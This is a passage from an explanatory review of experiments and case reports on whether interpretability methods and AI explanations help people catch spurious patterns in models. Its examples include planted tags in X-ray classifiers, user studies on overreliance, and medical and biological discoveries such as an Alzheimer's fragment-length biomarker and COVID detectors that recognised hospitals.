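If adding the tag to 100 such X-rays changed 90 of the answers to "pre-puberty", the score would be 0.9. The researchers counted a model as reliant on a signal if it scored above 0.85, and as normal if it scored below 0.1 for every signal and class.

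They tested four attribution methods: the plain gradient, integrated gradients, guided backpropagation, and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image. They also tested TCAV, which measures how much a model depends on a concept the user names. The user collects images that show the concept, such as X-rays with a tag, and trains a probe to find the concept's direction in the model's activations. TCAV then measures how strongly the score for a class rises along that direction. The last method ranked the training images by their influence on a given prediction.

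### Known signals, unknown signals and false alarms

For the attribution methods, the researchers compared heat maps using SSIM, a measure of visual similarity on which identical images score 1. They treated 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high.

A user who already suspects that a model relies on the tag can check the heat map for a tagged image, which would ideally highlight only the tag. On the hand X-rays, the maps from models that relied on the tag scored 0.65 to 0.81 for similarity to this ideal. For the blurred background, the similarity was only 0.13 to 0.21, so even a user who suspected blur would have learned little from the maps.

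A user who doesn't suspect anything may look only at images without the signal. To simulate this, the researchers compared the maps of reliant and normal models on ordinary images, reasoning that if the maps looked alike, nothing would alert the user. They concluded that the methods could not reliably reveal an unknown signal, but their scores support this less clearly than their wording suggests. For the tag on hand X-rays, three of the four methods scored between 0.35 and 0.39, which is weak similarity on the researchers' own scale, so the maps did differ. Some of that difference may come from training two separate models, and scoring two normal models against each other would show how much. However, a user usually has only one model and so can't make such a comparison.

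The methods also produced false alarms. When the researchers gave tagged images to normal models, the maps still resembled the ideal map for a model that relies on the tag, with a similarity of 0.46 to 0.61 for hands and 0.73 to 0.81 for dogs. A user would have seen the tag highlighted even though adding it rarely changed the model's answer. Guided backpropagation highlighted known tags best, but it also had the highest false-alarm score for hands, which fits its tendency to trace outlines in untrained networks.

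TCAV produced fewer false alarms. When the researchers tested for the tag, the stripes and the blur, it detected the first two but missed the blur. When they tested only anatomical concepts, such as the finger joints and the wrist, the results did not differ significantly between normal models and models that relied on a false pattern. They also examined ACE, which proposes concepts automatically by cutting images into segments. Its segmentation isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and was ineffective for stripes and blur.

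Ranking the training images by influence worked if the user started with a tagged image, because the most influential images tended to have tags too. But the user still had to choose a tagged image and notice what the top-ranked images had in common. A standard quality score for this method, the share of top-ranked images that belong to the correct class, was higher for models that relied on the tags, so it could make a defective model look better than a sound one.

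### Would people recommend the model?

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people to judge a model that identified dog breeds. About half had trained a machine learning model before. The researchers told a randomly chosen group that the model might be using false signals and gave the others no warning. Participants saw explanations from SmoothGrad, TCAV or the training-image ranking, or only the model's predictions, and rated how likely they were to recommend the model, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The median ratings were:

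| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Reliant model, no warning | Reliant model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only people who saw TCAV clearly rejected the reliant model, and only when warned. Explanations may have had some effect on the other groups, since all three lowered the reliant model's rating from 4 to 3, the middle of the scale. The warning also lowered the TCAV group's rating of the normal model by one point, so it may have worked partly by making people more suspicious in general.

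The methods in this study are now old, and they did not include sparse autoencoders. Sparse autoencoders might do better with unknown signals, but someone would still have to recognise one feature among thousands as a false pattern.

### A dispute about the measurements

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, argue that the similarity scores in this study are hard to interpret. They made artificial heat maps for the simple task of telling hearts from ovals, with a stripe as the planted signal. On the test for known signals, ideal maps, which highlighted the stripe whenever the model used it, scored 1.000, while maps of pure noise scored 0.965. The two kinds of map were just as hard to distinguish on the other tests.

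These figures conflict with a check by Adebayo and colleagues, who found that two images of random noise had an SSIM below 0.001. Scaling is a likely reason, because SSIM is close to 1 when all the differences are small relative to the range of values it assumes. The criticism therefore shows that the scores can mislead under some settings, but not that they did so in the original study.

Cardozo and colleagues propose a different measure. They train 100 models that rely on a signal and 100 that don't, and generate explanations from all of them. Then they train a classifier on explanations from 70 models of each kind to tell which kind an explanation came from, and test it on the remaining 30 of each. Their score is the classifier's accuracy, so 0.5 means that it found no useful information. In theory, the classifier's loss also measures how different the two sets of explanations are. For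 an ideal classifier and equal numbers of each kind,

loss = 1 − D_JS(P, Q)

Here P and Q are the distributions of explanations from reliant and normal models, and D_JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. The real classifiers were rarely close enough to ideal for this formula to hold, so the researchers report accuracy.

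On this measure, ideal heat maps scored 0.82 and pure noise scored 0.51. Heat maps from integrated gradients scored 0.72 to 0.83 on a set of simple flat shapes and 0.99 to 1.00 on a set of three-dimensional ones. On the three-dimensional shapes, the classifier succeeded even with images from an unaffected class that contained no signal, although the researchers could see nothing in those heat maps that a person could use.

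The explanations therefore contained information about signals that weren't in the image. But the classifier had learned from explanations of 140 models with known answers, all involving the type of signal it later had to detect. A scientist looking for an unknown shortcut has no such set of examples. Cardozo and colleagues did not test people, so their results don't contradict the experiment with 200 participants.

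### Clinicians and a biased model

Medical training might help people notice when a model relies on the wrong thing. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, a randomised experiment published in JAMA. They asked 457 clinicians in the United States to read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, look at their chest X-rays, and judge whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The clinicians also saw predictions from models, some of which were deliberately biased. For example, one rated pneumonia as likely in anyone aged 80 or over. Half of the clinicians were also given heat maps over the X-rays as explanations.

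Without a model, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. An accurate model raised this by 2.9 percentage points without explanations and by 4.4 points with them. A biased model lowered it by 11.3 points without explanations and by 9.1 points with them. The 2.3-point difference that explanations made with the biased model is not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). A modest benefit is possible, but even at the top of that interval, clinicians with explanations would have done about four points worse than they did without a model.

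### When the explanation is partly wrong

In the clinicians' trial, the patterns were false but the explanations were meant to describe the model correctly. An explanation can also misdescribe the model. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied how accurate an explanation was and measured how well people understood the decisions being explained.

Researchers invented a classifier for wavy lines that had no meaning, so participants could not rely on prior knowledge. Each line had 200 points and contained a peak (class A) or a valley (class B) 30 points wide. The rest of the line was random ups and downs of similar size. A heat map showed participants where to look on the line, without telling them to look for a peak or a valley. The researchers varied its accuracy by sliding it sideways, so that 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of it covered the right region.

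The 200 participants first predicted the class of 20 lines and learned the answer after each one. They then predicted 20 more without feedback. Random guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

| Accuracy of the heat map | Correct predictions | Participants who named the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

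The difference between the 100% and 85% accurate maps was inconclusive, but the 70% accurate map, which had only nine points out of place, was clearly worse than either. Baer and colleagues suggest a threshold somewhere between 100% and 70%. Below it, hardly anyone learned the rule. No participant in the two lowest groups got more than 75% of the predictions right, while many in the top group did.

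People with poor explanations often did not realise they had not understood. In the group with the least accurate maps, 37% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% in the group with perfect maps. Many described a wrong rule, such as an upward or downward trend. The maps highlighted some irrelevant stretches of the line, so some of these people may have correctly described the highlighted parts. Participants' ratings of the explanations were related to their performance only when the maps were perfect, and then only weakly to moderately.

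People who predicted accurately did not always name the right rule either. Of the 23 people in the top group who got at least 80% right, 12 named the right rule, nine named a wrong one and two named none. Some may have learned to recognise the shapes without being able to describe them, as the chess players may have done.

Every group in this experiment received a heat map, so the results can't show whether poor maps misled people or just didn't help. The classifier also never made a mistake. Baer and colleagues suggest varying the correctness of the model and the explanation separately, to see whether people notice a flawed rule when the explanation describes it accurately.

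### More confidence, similar accuracy

Language models can explain an answer by writing out their reasoning beforehand or by justifying the answer afterwards. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested whether such explanations help people predict what a model will do next. They showed 28 volunteers a yes/no question and GPT-4's answer, then asked them to predict the model's answer to a modified question. In a second phase, participants could also read GPT-4's explanation of its first answer.

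Participants' average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, about 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which could be chance. Explanations always came in the second phase, so practice may also have contributed to both changes.

The researchers read participants' notes to see how they used the explanations. Participants did well when an explanation stated a criterion that also applied to the new question. Some changed a correct prediction to a wrong one because of a convincing detail. One explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant took this as a sign that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth chose these cases as illustrations and don't say how often each kind occurred.

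They also asked language models to make similar predictions. Explanations raised a weaker judge's accuracy by about 30 percentage points on average, and a stronger one's by about 15. These averages cover explanations from three models, while the volunteers saw only GPT-4's, so the comparison is rough. Still, anyone who substituted a language model for human readers would probably have greatly overestimated how much the explanations helped people.

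### Explanations and evidence in fact-checking

A person who doubts an explanation can look at the evidence behind it. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 crowdworkers checked eight claims, such as that a windmill never generates as much energy as it took to build. For each claim, an AI system gave a verdict and a percentage for its certainty, and participants could open the two documents behind the verdict. One group also received an explanation of the verdict, another received an explanation of why the system was more or less certain, and a control group received no explanation. Participants then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

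Participants used 73.4% of the correct verdicts and 35.7% of the incorrect ones. The type of explanation made no statistically significant difference. People who read explanations of the verdict used slightly more of both the incorrect verdicts (39.5%, against 35.5% in the control group) and the correct ones (76.1% against 72.8%), but these differences could easily be due to chance.

Participants who were given explanations looked at less evidence. In the control group, 83% of participants opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the groups with explanations. Warren and colleagues suggest that the explanations often gave people enough information to decide. Relying on an explanation may be efficient when it is right, but it also means that fewer people saw the material that could have shown it to be wrong.

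The researchers also suggest that explanations didn't cause overreliance because the evidence was close at hand. This is plausible, since almost everyone opened at least some of the documents, while people in earlier studies rarely followed links to outside sources. But every group had access to the evidence, so the experiment can't show what would have happened without it.

People who trusted the system more also said they relied more on its explanations (r = 0.26) and less on the evidence (r = −0.29). These correlations don't show whether trust leads people to skip the evidence or whether reading the evidence reduces trust. The reported correlation between trust and following the system's advice is positive for all participants together (r = 0.43) but negative within each of the three groups. This is very unlikely when the groups have similar averages, so one of the signs may be a mistake.

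### Accepting good and bad advice alike

Overall accuracy can hide overreliance, because people who more often follow a model that is usually right will make better decisions even if they can't tell its good advice from its bad. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, therefore measured overreliance separately from overall accuracy. They asked 240 people in Germany and Austria to judge whether the prices of 16 used cars were reasonable. GPT-5.1 gave advice based on photographs and technical details, and the researchers chose the cars so that 75% of its advice was correct. Half of the participants also read short explanations of the advice.

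Explanations raised the acceptance of correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. Rejection of wrong advice was 40.0% without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that was not statistically significant. The share of correct decisions is

accuracy = q·a + (1 − q)·r

where q is the share of advice that is correct, a is how often people accept correct advice, and r is how often they reject wrong advice. With q = 0.75, explanations raised accuracy from 62.4% to 65.4%. But participants would have reached 75% by accepting everything, and the researchers found no sign that explanations improved their ability to distinguish good advice from bad.

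In a search for new patterns, most candidates may be false. If only one in five were real and people behaved as they did with the cars, the formula gives a slight drop in accuracy with explanations, from 46.0% to 45.1%. This is only an illustration, because people might well become more sceptical after seeing many false candidates.

In the second part of the experiment, half of the participants saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the technical details, as well as the overall advice. The researchers expected disagreement between these two verdicts to warn people about mistakes, but rejection of wrong advice fell from 41.9% to 35.8%. Acceptance of correct advice rose from 69.8% to 74.7%. People accepted more advice when the two verdicts agreed, and did not change their behaviour when the verdicts disagreed.

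The researchers had chosen the cars so that the overall advice was correct 75% of the time whether or not the sources agreed. Participants didn't know this, and outside the experiment agreement between separate sources is often a good sign. Scientists can easily make the same mistake, since even the links that both single-cell models shared predicted experimental results poorly.

### What might explain these results

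People may miss false patterns because they look only for what they already suspect. Adebayo and colleagues tested part of this idea by warning a randomly chosen group of participants about false signals, which helped people using TCAV but not those using the other methods. They did not record what participants looked for, so they did not directly test whether attention explains the result; that explanation is an inference. TCAV itself also has this limitation, because it can only test concepts that someone has named.

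Another possible reason is confirmation bias, the tendency to seek out and accept evidence for what one already believes. It would make false patterns especially hard to catch when they sound plausible, which the asthma rule does not. These experiments provide almost no direct evidence about it. Baer and colleagues deliberately excluded prior beliefs. Warren and colleagues asked how familiar people were with each claim and found that familiarity did not affect the results, but people can be familiar with a claim without believing it. In the car experiment, people saw the advice before they gave their own opinion, so nobody knows how often it matched what they would have thought without it. A direct test would record each person's opinion first, then randomly give them an explanation that supports or contradicts it, and separately vary whether the explanation is true.

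People may also treat a fluent explanation as evidence. Some effects of explanations are well measured because researchers assigned the explanations at random. The explanations led people to open fewer documents in the fact-checking study and to accept correct advice about cars more often. The rise in confidence among the 28 volunteers is weaker evidence because there was no separate control group. None of these studies varied an explanation's fluency while keeping its content the same, so it remains a guess that fluency caused the effects. Mishra and colleagues' suggestion that visible agreement persuades people is also a guess, since they measured how often people accepted advice but not why. Participants in the fact-checking study also wrote that they found evidence more credible when it contained numbers, although they couldn't see where the numbers came from.

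### From crowdworkers to scientists

Most of these participants were members of the public doing a short task outside their field. The car experiment took a median of 17 minutes for 16 decisions, and the wavy-line experiment took about 12 minutes. Participants had little to lose from a mistake, and they couldn't collect more data. Scientists know how their data were produced, and they can spend months on one pattern and repeat measurements. These advantages probably make them better at rejecting false patterns, so the exact percentages from these experiments shouldn't be applied to them.

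Other differences put scientists at a disadvantage. A scientist may have a theory to defend or need a result to publish, whereas a crowdworker has no reason to prefer one answer. Participants in the wavy-line experiment received feedback after each practice trial, but a scientist looking at a new pattern may wait years to learn whether it was real. Expertise doesn't fully protect scientists either. The clinicians in the 2023 trial were working on a familiar kind of problem and still became less accurate when a biased model advised them. However, they were reading descriptions of patients and could not examine anyone or order another test.

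An explanation can make people more willing to accept a conclusion without helping them judge whether it is true. This is the finding most likely to carry over to other settings. The car experiment showed it clearly, and the smaller changes in the fact-checking study point the same way. The strength of the effect among scientists examining their own data is unknown. A laboratory could measure it by having a colleague plant false signals in a random half of its datasets before analysis, without saying which ones. The scientists would interpret the resulting models as usual and list the patterns they would follow up, and the colleague would then reveal which of those were planted.

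## Case reports from medicine and biology

Unlike the researchers in the experiments with planted signals, scientists who find an unexpected pattern in their own data don't already know whether it is false, so they have to collect new evidence. In five cases from medicine and biology, a network's predictions surprised specialists, and people then tried to work out what the network had found. The first case dates from January 2026 and is still open. The other four began between 2018 and 2023 with networks that are now old, so they are best read as history. Later studies have returned to two of them.

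### Alzheimer's disease and the length of DNA fragments

Dying cells release short pieces of DNA, known as cell-free DNA, into the blood. Inside a cell, DNA winds around clusters of proteins in units called nucleosomes, and the wound part resists the enzymes that cut DNA. Many fragments in the blood therefore have typical lengths, such as 147 base pairs (the letters of DNA) for the core of a nucleosome, or 167 with the short link to the next one. The fragments also carry chemical marks, called methylation, which differ between cell types and help researchers identify where a fragment came from.

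Prima Mente, a company that studies brain diseases, trained a model called Pleiades on 1.9 trillion tokens of human DNA, each standing for a letter or a methylation mark. The company then trained a classifier to detect Alzheimer's disease from Pleiades's activations, using blood from 81 people in a University of Oxford study, about half of whom had a diagnosis. This classifier combined the fragments from each selected region of the genome, then combined the regions into one prediction per person. The classifier performed well, but Prima Mente couldn't tell which signals it was using.

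Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, worked with Prima Mente to analyze the Pleiades model and published the results in January 2026 as *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*. Probes could recover each DNA fragment's methylation and length from the model's last layer. Goodfire then trained a sparse autoencoder on that layer and used attribution to trace the classifier's decisions back to the autoencoder's features. Nine features accounted for most of the classification performance, and all nine correlated strongly with fragment length. The researchers had expected methylation to dominate, because earlier studies had linked methylation, but not fragment length, to Alzheimer's.

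The attribution is better evidence than the probes. A fragment's length is closely tied to the number of tokens in the input, so a probe could probably read it from an untrained network too. Goodfire also plotted the activations and found that they form a U-shaped curve as fragments get longer. Goodfire suggests that Pleiades represents certain lengths with special precision, but describes the evidence inconsistently. In one passage, the curve bends least near 167 base pairs, and in another, the bending peaks at 147 and 167. If either a strong or a weak bend can count as a sign of importance, researchers can easily find one near a length that biologists already know.

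### From nine features to eleven measurements

Goodfire next built a logistic regression that a person could interpret. Its candidate inputs were seven measures of fragment length, including the median and the share of fragments shorter than a nucleosome core, in each of 354 regions of the genome, for a total of 2,478. Goodfire chose the measures partly from its analysis of Pleiades and partly from cancer research.

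Goodfire replaced each value with its rank among the regions for the same person, to reduce differences caused by how laboratories handled the blood. If someone's median lengths in three regions are 160, 165 and 170, their ranks are 1, 2 and 3. A person whose fragments are all ten base pairs shorter gets the same ranks. The simple model's output therefore depends only on which regions have relatively short fragments, not on overall length. This may not be quite the same pattern as in the nine features, which respond to the length of single fragments.

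With 2,478 candidate measures and only 81 people, some will separate patients from controls by chance. Goodfire tried to remove these with 100 bootstrap samples. Each sample consisted of 81 random draws from the original 81 people, with repeats allowed, so it typically contained about 51 different people. Goodfire kept the 11 measures that its selection procedure chose in at least 90 of the samples.

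Resampling removes measures that depend on a few unusual people, but it can't replace new data, because every sample comes from the same 81 people. As a hypothetical, simplified rule, suppose the procedure chose a measure whenever the difference between patients and controls exceeded 1.96 standard errors, the usual 5% threshold. A measure would pass in 90% of the samples if its difference in the original data was about 3.2 standard errors. Roughly one useless measure in 800 would reach that level by chance, or about three of the 2,478, and drawing 1,000 samples instead of 100 would not remove them.

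Resampling also can't detect a systematic fault. If staff had left the patients' blood standing longer than the controls', and the delay had changed the fragments, the difference would appear in all 100 samples. To detect such a fault, researchers need blood that other staff collected from other people.

### The second cohort

Goodfire tested its models on 25 people from a separate cohort called OPTIMA. For comparison, it built models in the same way from methylation and from estimates of which cell types the fragments came from.

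| Measures in the model | AUROC on the second cohort | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.79 |
| Cell type | 0.54 | 0.31 to 0.78 |
| Length and methylation | 0.84 | 0.67 to 0.99 |
| Length and cell type | 0.83 | 0.65 to 0.96 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66 to 0.97 |

This is the most important evidence in the case, because the second cohort was not used to choose the 11 measures. The interval for fragment length lies just above 0.5, so the model probably did better than chance. But the interval is wide, because one person in a group of 25 can change the AUROC a lot. If 12 people had Alzheimer's and 13 did not (an invented split), there would be 156 patient-control pairs, and each patient would appear in 13 of them. Moving one patient from the top of the ranking to the bottom would lower the AUROC by about 0.08.

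Fragment length scored 0.23 higher than methylation in the table, but the data are compatible with both a large advantage for fragment length and none. The two intervals overlap between 0.56 and 0.79, though overlap alone doesn't prove that the models are equally good. Both models scored the same 25 people, so the right comparison is an interval for the difference between their scores. Its width depends on how strongly the two models' errors are correlated. If the errors were uncorrelated, the published intervals would imply a range of roughly −0.09 to 0.55, which includes zero. With a correlation of 0.5, the range would be about 0.00 to 0.46.

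Goodfire mentions that the second cohort may differ from the first in age, in how doctors diagnosed people, and in how staff collected and processed the blood. Age matters because it changes cell-free DNA even in people without Alzheimer's. Teo, Capri and colleagues (2018), in *Cell‐free DNA as a biomarker of aging*, compared blood from different age groups and found changes in how the cells had packed their DNA. *Genomic and fragmentomic landscapes of cell-free DNA in aging and disease*, which describes a dataset of 1,446 people, reports that the distribution of fragment sizes changes as people age.

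The patients and controls in the first cohort had similar ages. If the patients in the second cohort were older than its controls, a model could separate them partly by age. Even if ages were well matched within the second cohort, the age difference between the cohorts could distort the comparison of methylation and fragment length, because methylation changes with age. A rule fitted to people of one age may fail for people of another, even though the disease affects methylation in both groups. The model that transferred better from one cohort to the other in the table may therefore not be the one with the stronger signal of disease. A larger study could address this by matching patients and controls at several ages and comparing the models within each age group.

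### Would other illnesses produce the same signal?

Cancer researchers have used fragment patterns for longer, and their experience gives a reason for caution. *Fragmentation signatures in cancer patients resemble those of patients with vascular or autoimmune diseases* (Curtis, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports an accidental discovery. The researchers were looking for hidden cancers in people with blood clots in their veins, and noticed that many had fragments like those of cancer patients, although few had cancer.

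They then compared 882 people, including healthy controls and patients with cancer, blood clots or one of three autoimmune diseases. A classifier trained only on cancer patients and healthy people had a threshold intended to give a 2% false alarm rate. It wrongly identified cancer in 48% of people with blood clots, 57% with lupus, 50% with dermatomyositis (a disease of the skin and muscles) and 14% with systemic sclerosis. The unusual fragments were also associated with high levels of proteins that indicate inflammation. Curtis and colleagues think inflammation probably produces the pattern in all these diseases, but acknowledge that they have shown only an association.

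A similar problem could affect the Alzheimer's result. Comparing patients with healthy people can show that fragments differ, but not that Alzheimer's causes the difference. Older people often have vascular or inflammatory conditions, which might be more common among the patients. The cancer researchers addressed this problem by including people with other illnesses when they trained a classifier on fragments and blood proteins to distinguish cancer, vascular or autoimmune disease, and good health. False alarms for cancer fell from 40% to 6.7% among people with blood clots, and from 44% to 0.9% among those with dermatomyositis.

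As one such check, Goodfire applied its final model to people with Parkinson's disease. The AUROC was 0.51 (95% confidence interval 0.41 to 0.62), which Goodfire takes as a sign that the model detects Alzheimer's specifically and not brain disease in general. The result is some evidence for that, but a model can also score near 0.5 because the new samples differ in age or handling, as may have happened with the methylation model. The check also didn't test for inflammation or vascular disease.

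Blood handling is a serious concern for any measure of fragment length. Curtis and colleagues found that fragment lengths differed between two types of blood tube, which also had different waiting times before processing. They corrected for this by comparing each sample with healthy controls from the same type of tube. Goodfire's ranks may remove an effect that is equal across the genome, but they would not remove one that is stronger in some regions.

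### Where the Alzheimer's finding stands

Goodfire published this account of its own product on its own website, and both companies benefit if the finding is true. But Goodfire calls the work an early proof of concept and acknowledges that the first cohort is small and comes from one university, and that the intervals are wide. It also warns that fragment length may be predictive because of a confounder or the way the data were collected, and that establishing a biological mechanism would take experiments beyond the scope of the study.

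In *How we identified a novel class of biomarkers for Alzheimer’s detection*, a page for prospective customers, Goodfire uses the words "If validated" and says that experimental validation is under way and a publication will follow. As of early October 2026, no result from the larger cohorts appears to be public. The trade publication GEN reports that Pleiades is in a clinical study at 15 sites in the United Kingdom. It also gives a success rate of 89% for detecting early Alzheimer's and Parkinson's, but this figure describes the full model and wouldn't show that fragment length is the reason for its accuracy. *Human whole epigenome modelling for clinical applications with Pleiades*, a 2025 preprint, also claims accurate detection of both diseases. The abstract of *Generating and decoding methylated DNA with a Human Epigenetic Foundation Model*, the version presented at a machine learning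 conference in 2026, mentions neither disease.

Another group provides weak support. According to the description of the ageing dataset, fragment analysis detected Alzheimer's among 645 people, but no accuracy is given. The dataset is probably related to Annapragada, Foda and colleagues (2026), *Cell-free DNA fragmentomes for noninvasive detection of liver cirrhosis and other diseases*, because two of the cohorts are almost the same size in both. That study of 1,576 people developed a test for liver disease and found changes in fragments across other illnesses, but its abstract does not claim to detect Alzheimer's. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *AI-Based Liquid Biopsy May Detect Liver Fibrosis, Cirrhosis and Chronic Disease Signals* (2026) explains that the study had too few people to develop separate classifiers for the other conditions, including brain diseases. Several of the study's researchers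 have also founded companies in this field.

For now, fragment length seems worth testing in a larger study. Interpretability gave Prima Mente a reason to examine 2,478 measures of one kind before the many other signals its model might have used.

### A structural class of antibiotics

Researchers got much further in the second case, from December 2023, because they could test their predictions in a laboratory. In *Discovery of a structural class of antibiotics with explainable deep learning*, Wong, Zheng and colleagues looked for compounds that kill bacteria without harming human cells. According to a later review, *Advances in deep learning for antimicrobial research*, the team measured the effects of 39,312 compounds, trained networks on the results, and used them to predict the effects of 12,076,365 compounds.

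Wong and colleagues used graph neural networks, which represent a molecule as atoms connected by bonds. These networks can predict that a compound will work, but a list of promising compounds doesn't show what they have in common. The researchers therefore looked for a "rationale" for each prediction, a part of the molecule that still gets a high score for antibiotic activity on its own. According to *Artificial intelligence for antimicrobial resistance*, a review, they used Monte Carlo tree search, which tries many sequences of steps and spends most of its time on the promising ones. Here each step removes a piece of the molecule.

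In a hypothetical example, a network gives a molecule a score of 0.80. Removing a side chain lowers the score only to 0.78, but removing a ring of atoms lowers it to 0.10. The search would discard the side chain, keep the ring, and continue trimming. If many promising compounds have the same rationale, they form a possible structural class.

The team then tested 283 compounds in the laboratory, or about one for every 43,000 predictions. Compounds that worked against *Staphylococcus aureus*, a common cause of infection, belonged to the proposed classes more often than would otherwise be expected. One class was active against the drug-resistant bacteria MRSA and vancomycin-resistant enterococci, which did not readily develop resistance to it. It also reduced the number of bacteria in mice with MRSA infections of the skin or thigh. The researchers described it as one of the first new classes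 of antibiotics in 60 years, according to the trade publication GEN, which also noted that Felix Wong and James Collins, who led the study, both had roles at the company Integrated Biosciences.

The surprising finding was the new class of compounds, and the experiments settled the main claim about it. A compound that clears an infection in mice does so whether or not anyone has interpreted the network correctly. The explanation is harder to confirm. Compounds with a rationale succeeded more often, which suggests that the parts of the molecules it identifies carry useful information but doesn't prove that those parts attack the bacteria. Chemists could test this by comparing versions of a compound changed slightly inside the rationale with versions changed elsewhere.

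A network at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology picked out an earlier antibiotic, halicin, without identifying a reason, which shows that a drug candidate can pass an experiment without an explanation. In a Q&A from GARDP (2026), an organisation that supports antibiotic development, Melis Anahtar, a co-author of the 2023 study, says that the non-profit Phare Bio is developing halicin further. Nature's *‘Explainable’ AI identifies a new class of antibiotics* (2023) summarises the 2023 class's activity in the laboratory and in animals. There appears to be no published human trial of that class, and many compounds that cure mice turn out to be unsafe or ineffective in people.

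### Sex in photographs of the retina

In a 2018 study in Nature Biomedical Engineering, Poplin and colleagues at Google trained networks to predict risk factors for heart disease from photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. The training images came from 284,335 patients. The networks could also tell whether a photograph came from a man or a woman, with an AUROC of 0.97. Eye doctors, who look at such photographs every day, were surprised that the images contained this information.

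Poplin and colleagues used heat maps to see which parts of the images influenced the networks' predictions. The maps highlighted parts of the eye such as the blood vessels and the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the retina. This made it less likely that the networks relied on a label or the edge of the image. But the maps only suggested where to look and did not provide a testable claim.

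In a study published in PNAS Nexus in 2023, Delavari and colleagues trained a network to predict sex from retinal images, studied its attribution maps, and wrote down 14 hypotheses about how male and female retinas differ. They tested all 14 by measuring a separate set of images and found significant differences for nine. They then tested those nine on another new set and confirmed five. In male eyes, the blood vessels were longer, had more branches and more branching points, and covered more of one quarter of the retina, and the area around the optic disc was darker.

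The second test was worth doing. If all 14 hypotheses had been false, on average 0.7 of them would have passed the first test at a 5% threshold, but only about 0.035 would have passed both. Four of the nine hypotheses that passed the first test failed the second. Some of those four may describe real effects that are too weak to detect reliably, but without the second test, readers could not have told them from the other five.

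Delavari and colleagues also tested whether people could use the traits they had found. Before training, 26 ophthalmologists did no better than chance at telling male and female retinas apart, and no better than a group without medical expertise. After the researchers taught them the traits, the ophthalmologists did significantly better. This resembles the test with the chess grandmasters, except that the doctors also received a description in words.

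The five differences are now findings about retinas, and other researchers can measure them without a network. Because the tests measured only eyes, they do not show whether the network relies on these differences or how much of its accuracy they explain. Vessel length, branches and branching points overlap heavily, so the five traits may amount to only two or three separate differences. Their biological cause is still unknown.

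### Race in X-rays

In a 2022 paper in The Lancet Digital Health, Gichoya and colleagues trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images. For X-rays, the AUROC was between 0.91 and 0.99, and it stayed high when they tested the networks on images from other hospitals. Radiologists know of no feature in these images that would let them predict race.

The team tested possible explanations one at a time. Body mass index alone predicted race with an AUROC of only 0.55, and the patients' diseases reached 0.61. The networks could also predict race from images of different parts of the body. They could still do so when the researchers filtered the X-rays to remove either the fine detail or the broad shapes, even from some images in which people could hardly see anything. The signal was therefore spread widely, and none of the explanations the team tested could account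 for it alone. The tests did not rule out a combination of several weak signals, or a cause the team had not thought to measure.

One such possibility is the way hospitals take and process X-rays, which William Lotter examined in Nature Communications in 2024 using two large public collections of chest X-rays. He found that changing technical properties of the images, such as the range of brightness and how closely the picture was cropped, changed the networks' predictions of race. The original collections also contained differences of this kind between racial groups. For example, some patients have X-rays taken at the bedside with a portable machine, while others stand in front of a fixed one, and a network can learn to recognise the difference in the images.

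Lotter intervened on the input, which gives better evidence of a cause than a heat map would. He also showed that taking these technical differences into account reduced a known bias, in which networks missed disease more often in some groups of patients. But changing a stored image only imitates a change to the machine. Lotter also expects that many factors besides image acquisition contribute to the predictions, and nobody has accounted for the rest of the signal.

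The predictions held up in other hospitals, but the pattern, like the asthma rule, could come from practices the hospitals share rather than from something in the body. These results therefore don't show that race is a biological category visible on an X-ray.

### COVID-19 detectors that recognised the hospital

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many groups trained networks to detect the disease in chest X-rays and reported high accuracy. In a 2021 paper in Nature Machine Intelligence, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee examined how such networks reached their answers. Many groups had taken their positive images from new collections of COVID-19 cases and negative images from older collections at other hospitals. A network could do well on such data just by recognising where an image came from.

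DeGrave and colleagues trained networks in the same way and found an AUROC above 0.99 on held-out images from the original sources, but about 0.70 on images from other hospitals. Testing on the held-out images could not reveal the problem because they had the same link between disease and source as the training images. The researchers also tried a second dataset, in which the positive and negative images came from the same region of Spain, but the networks again did worse on outside images.

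The researchers used attribution to find out what the networks had learned instead. The heat maps often highlighted the edges of the image and the letters that technicians place beside the body to mark left and right. The researchers also trained a generative network to make negative images look positive and vice versa, much as Ludwig and Mullainathan changed faces to alter the predicted risk of detention. The altered X-rays differed in the lungs, as they should, but also in the markers. Swapping markers between real images changed the predictions, which confirmed that the networks used them.

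This case is convincing because it combined several methods. The drop in performance at new hospitals revealed a problem but not its cause. The heat maps suggested a cause, but such maps can highlight a tag that a model hardly uses, as Adebayo and colleagues later found with hand X-rays. Editing the markers tested the suspicion directly. But the markers are only one of several shortcuts, and removing them would not have made the networks reliable.

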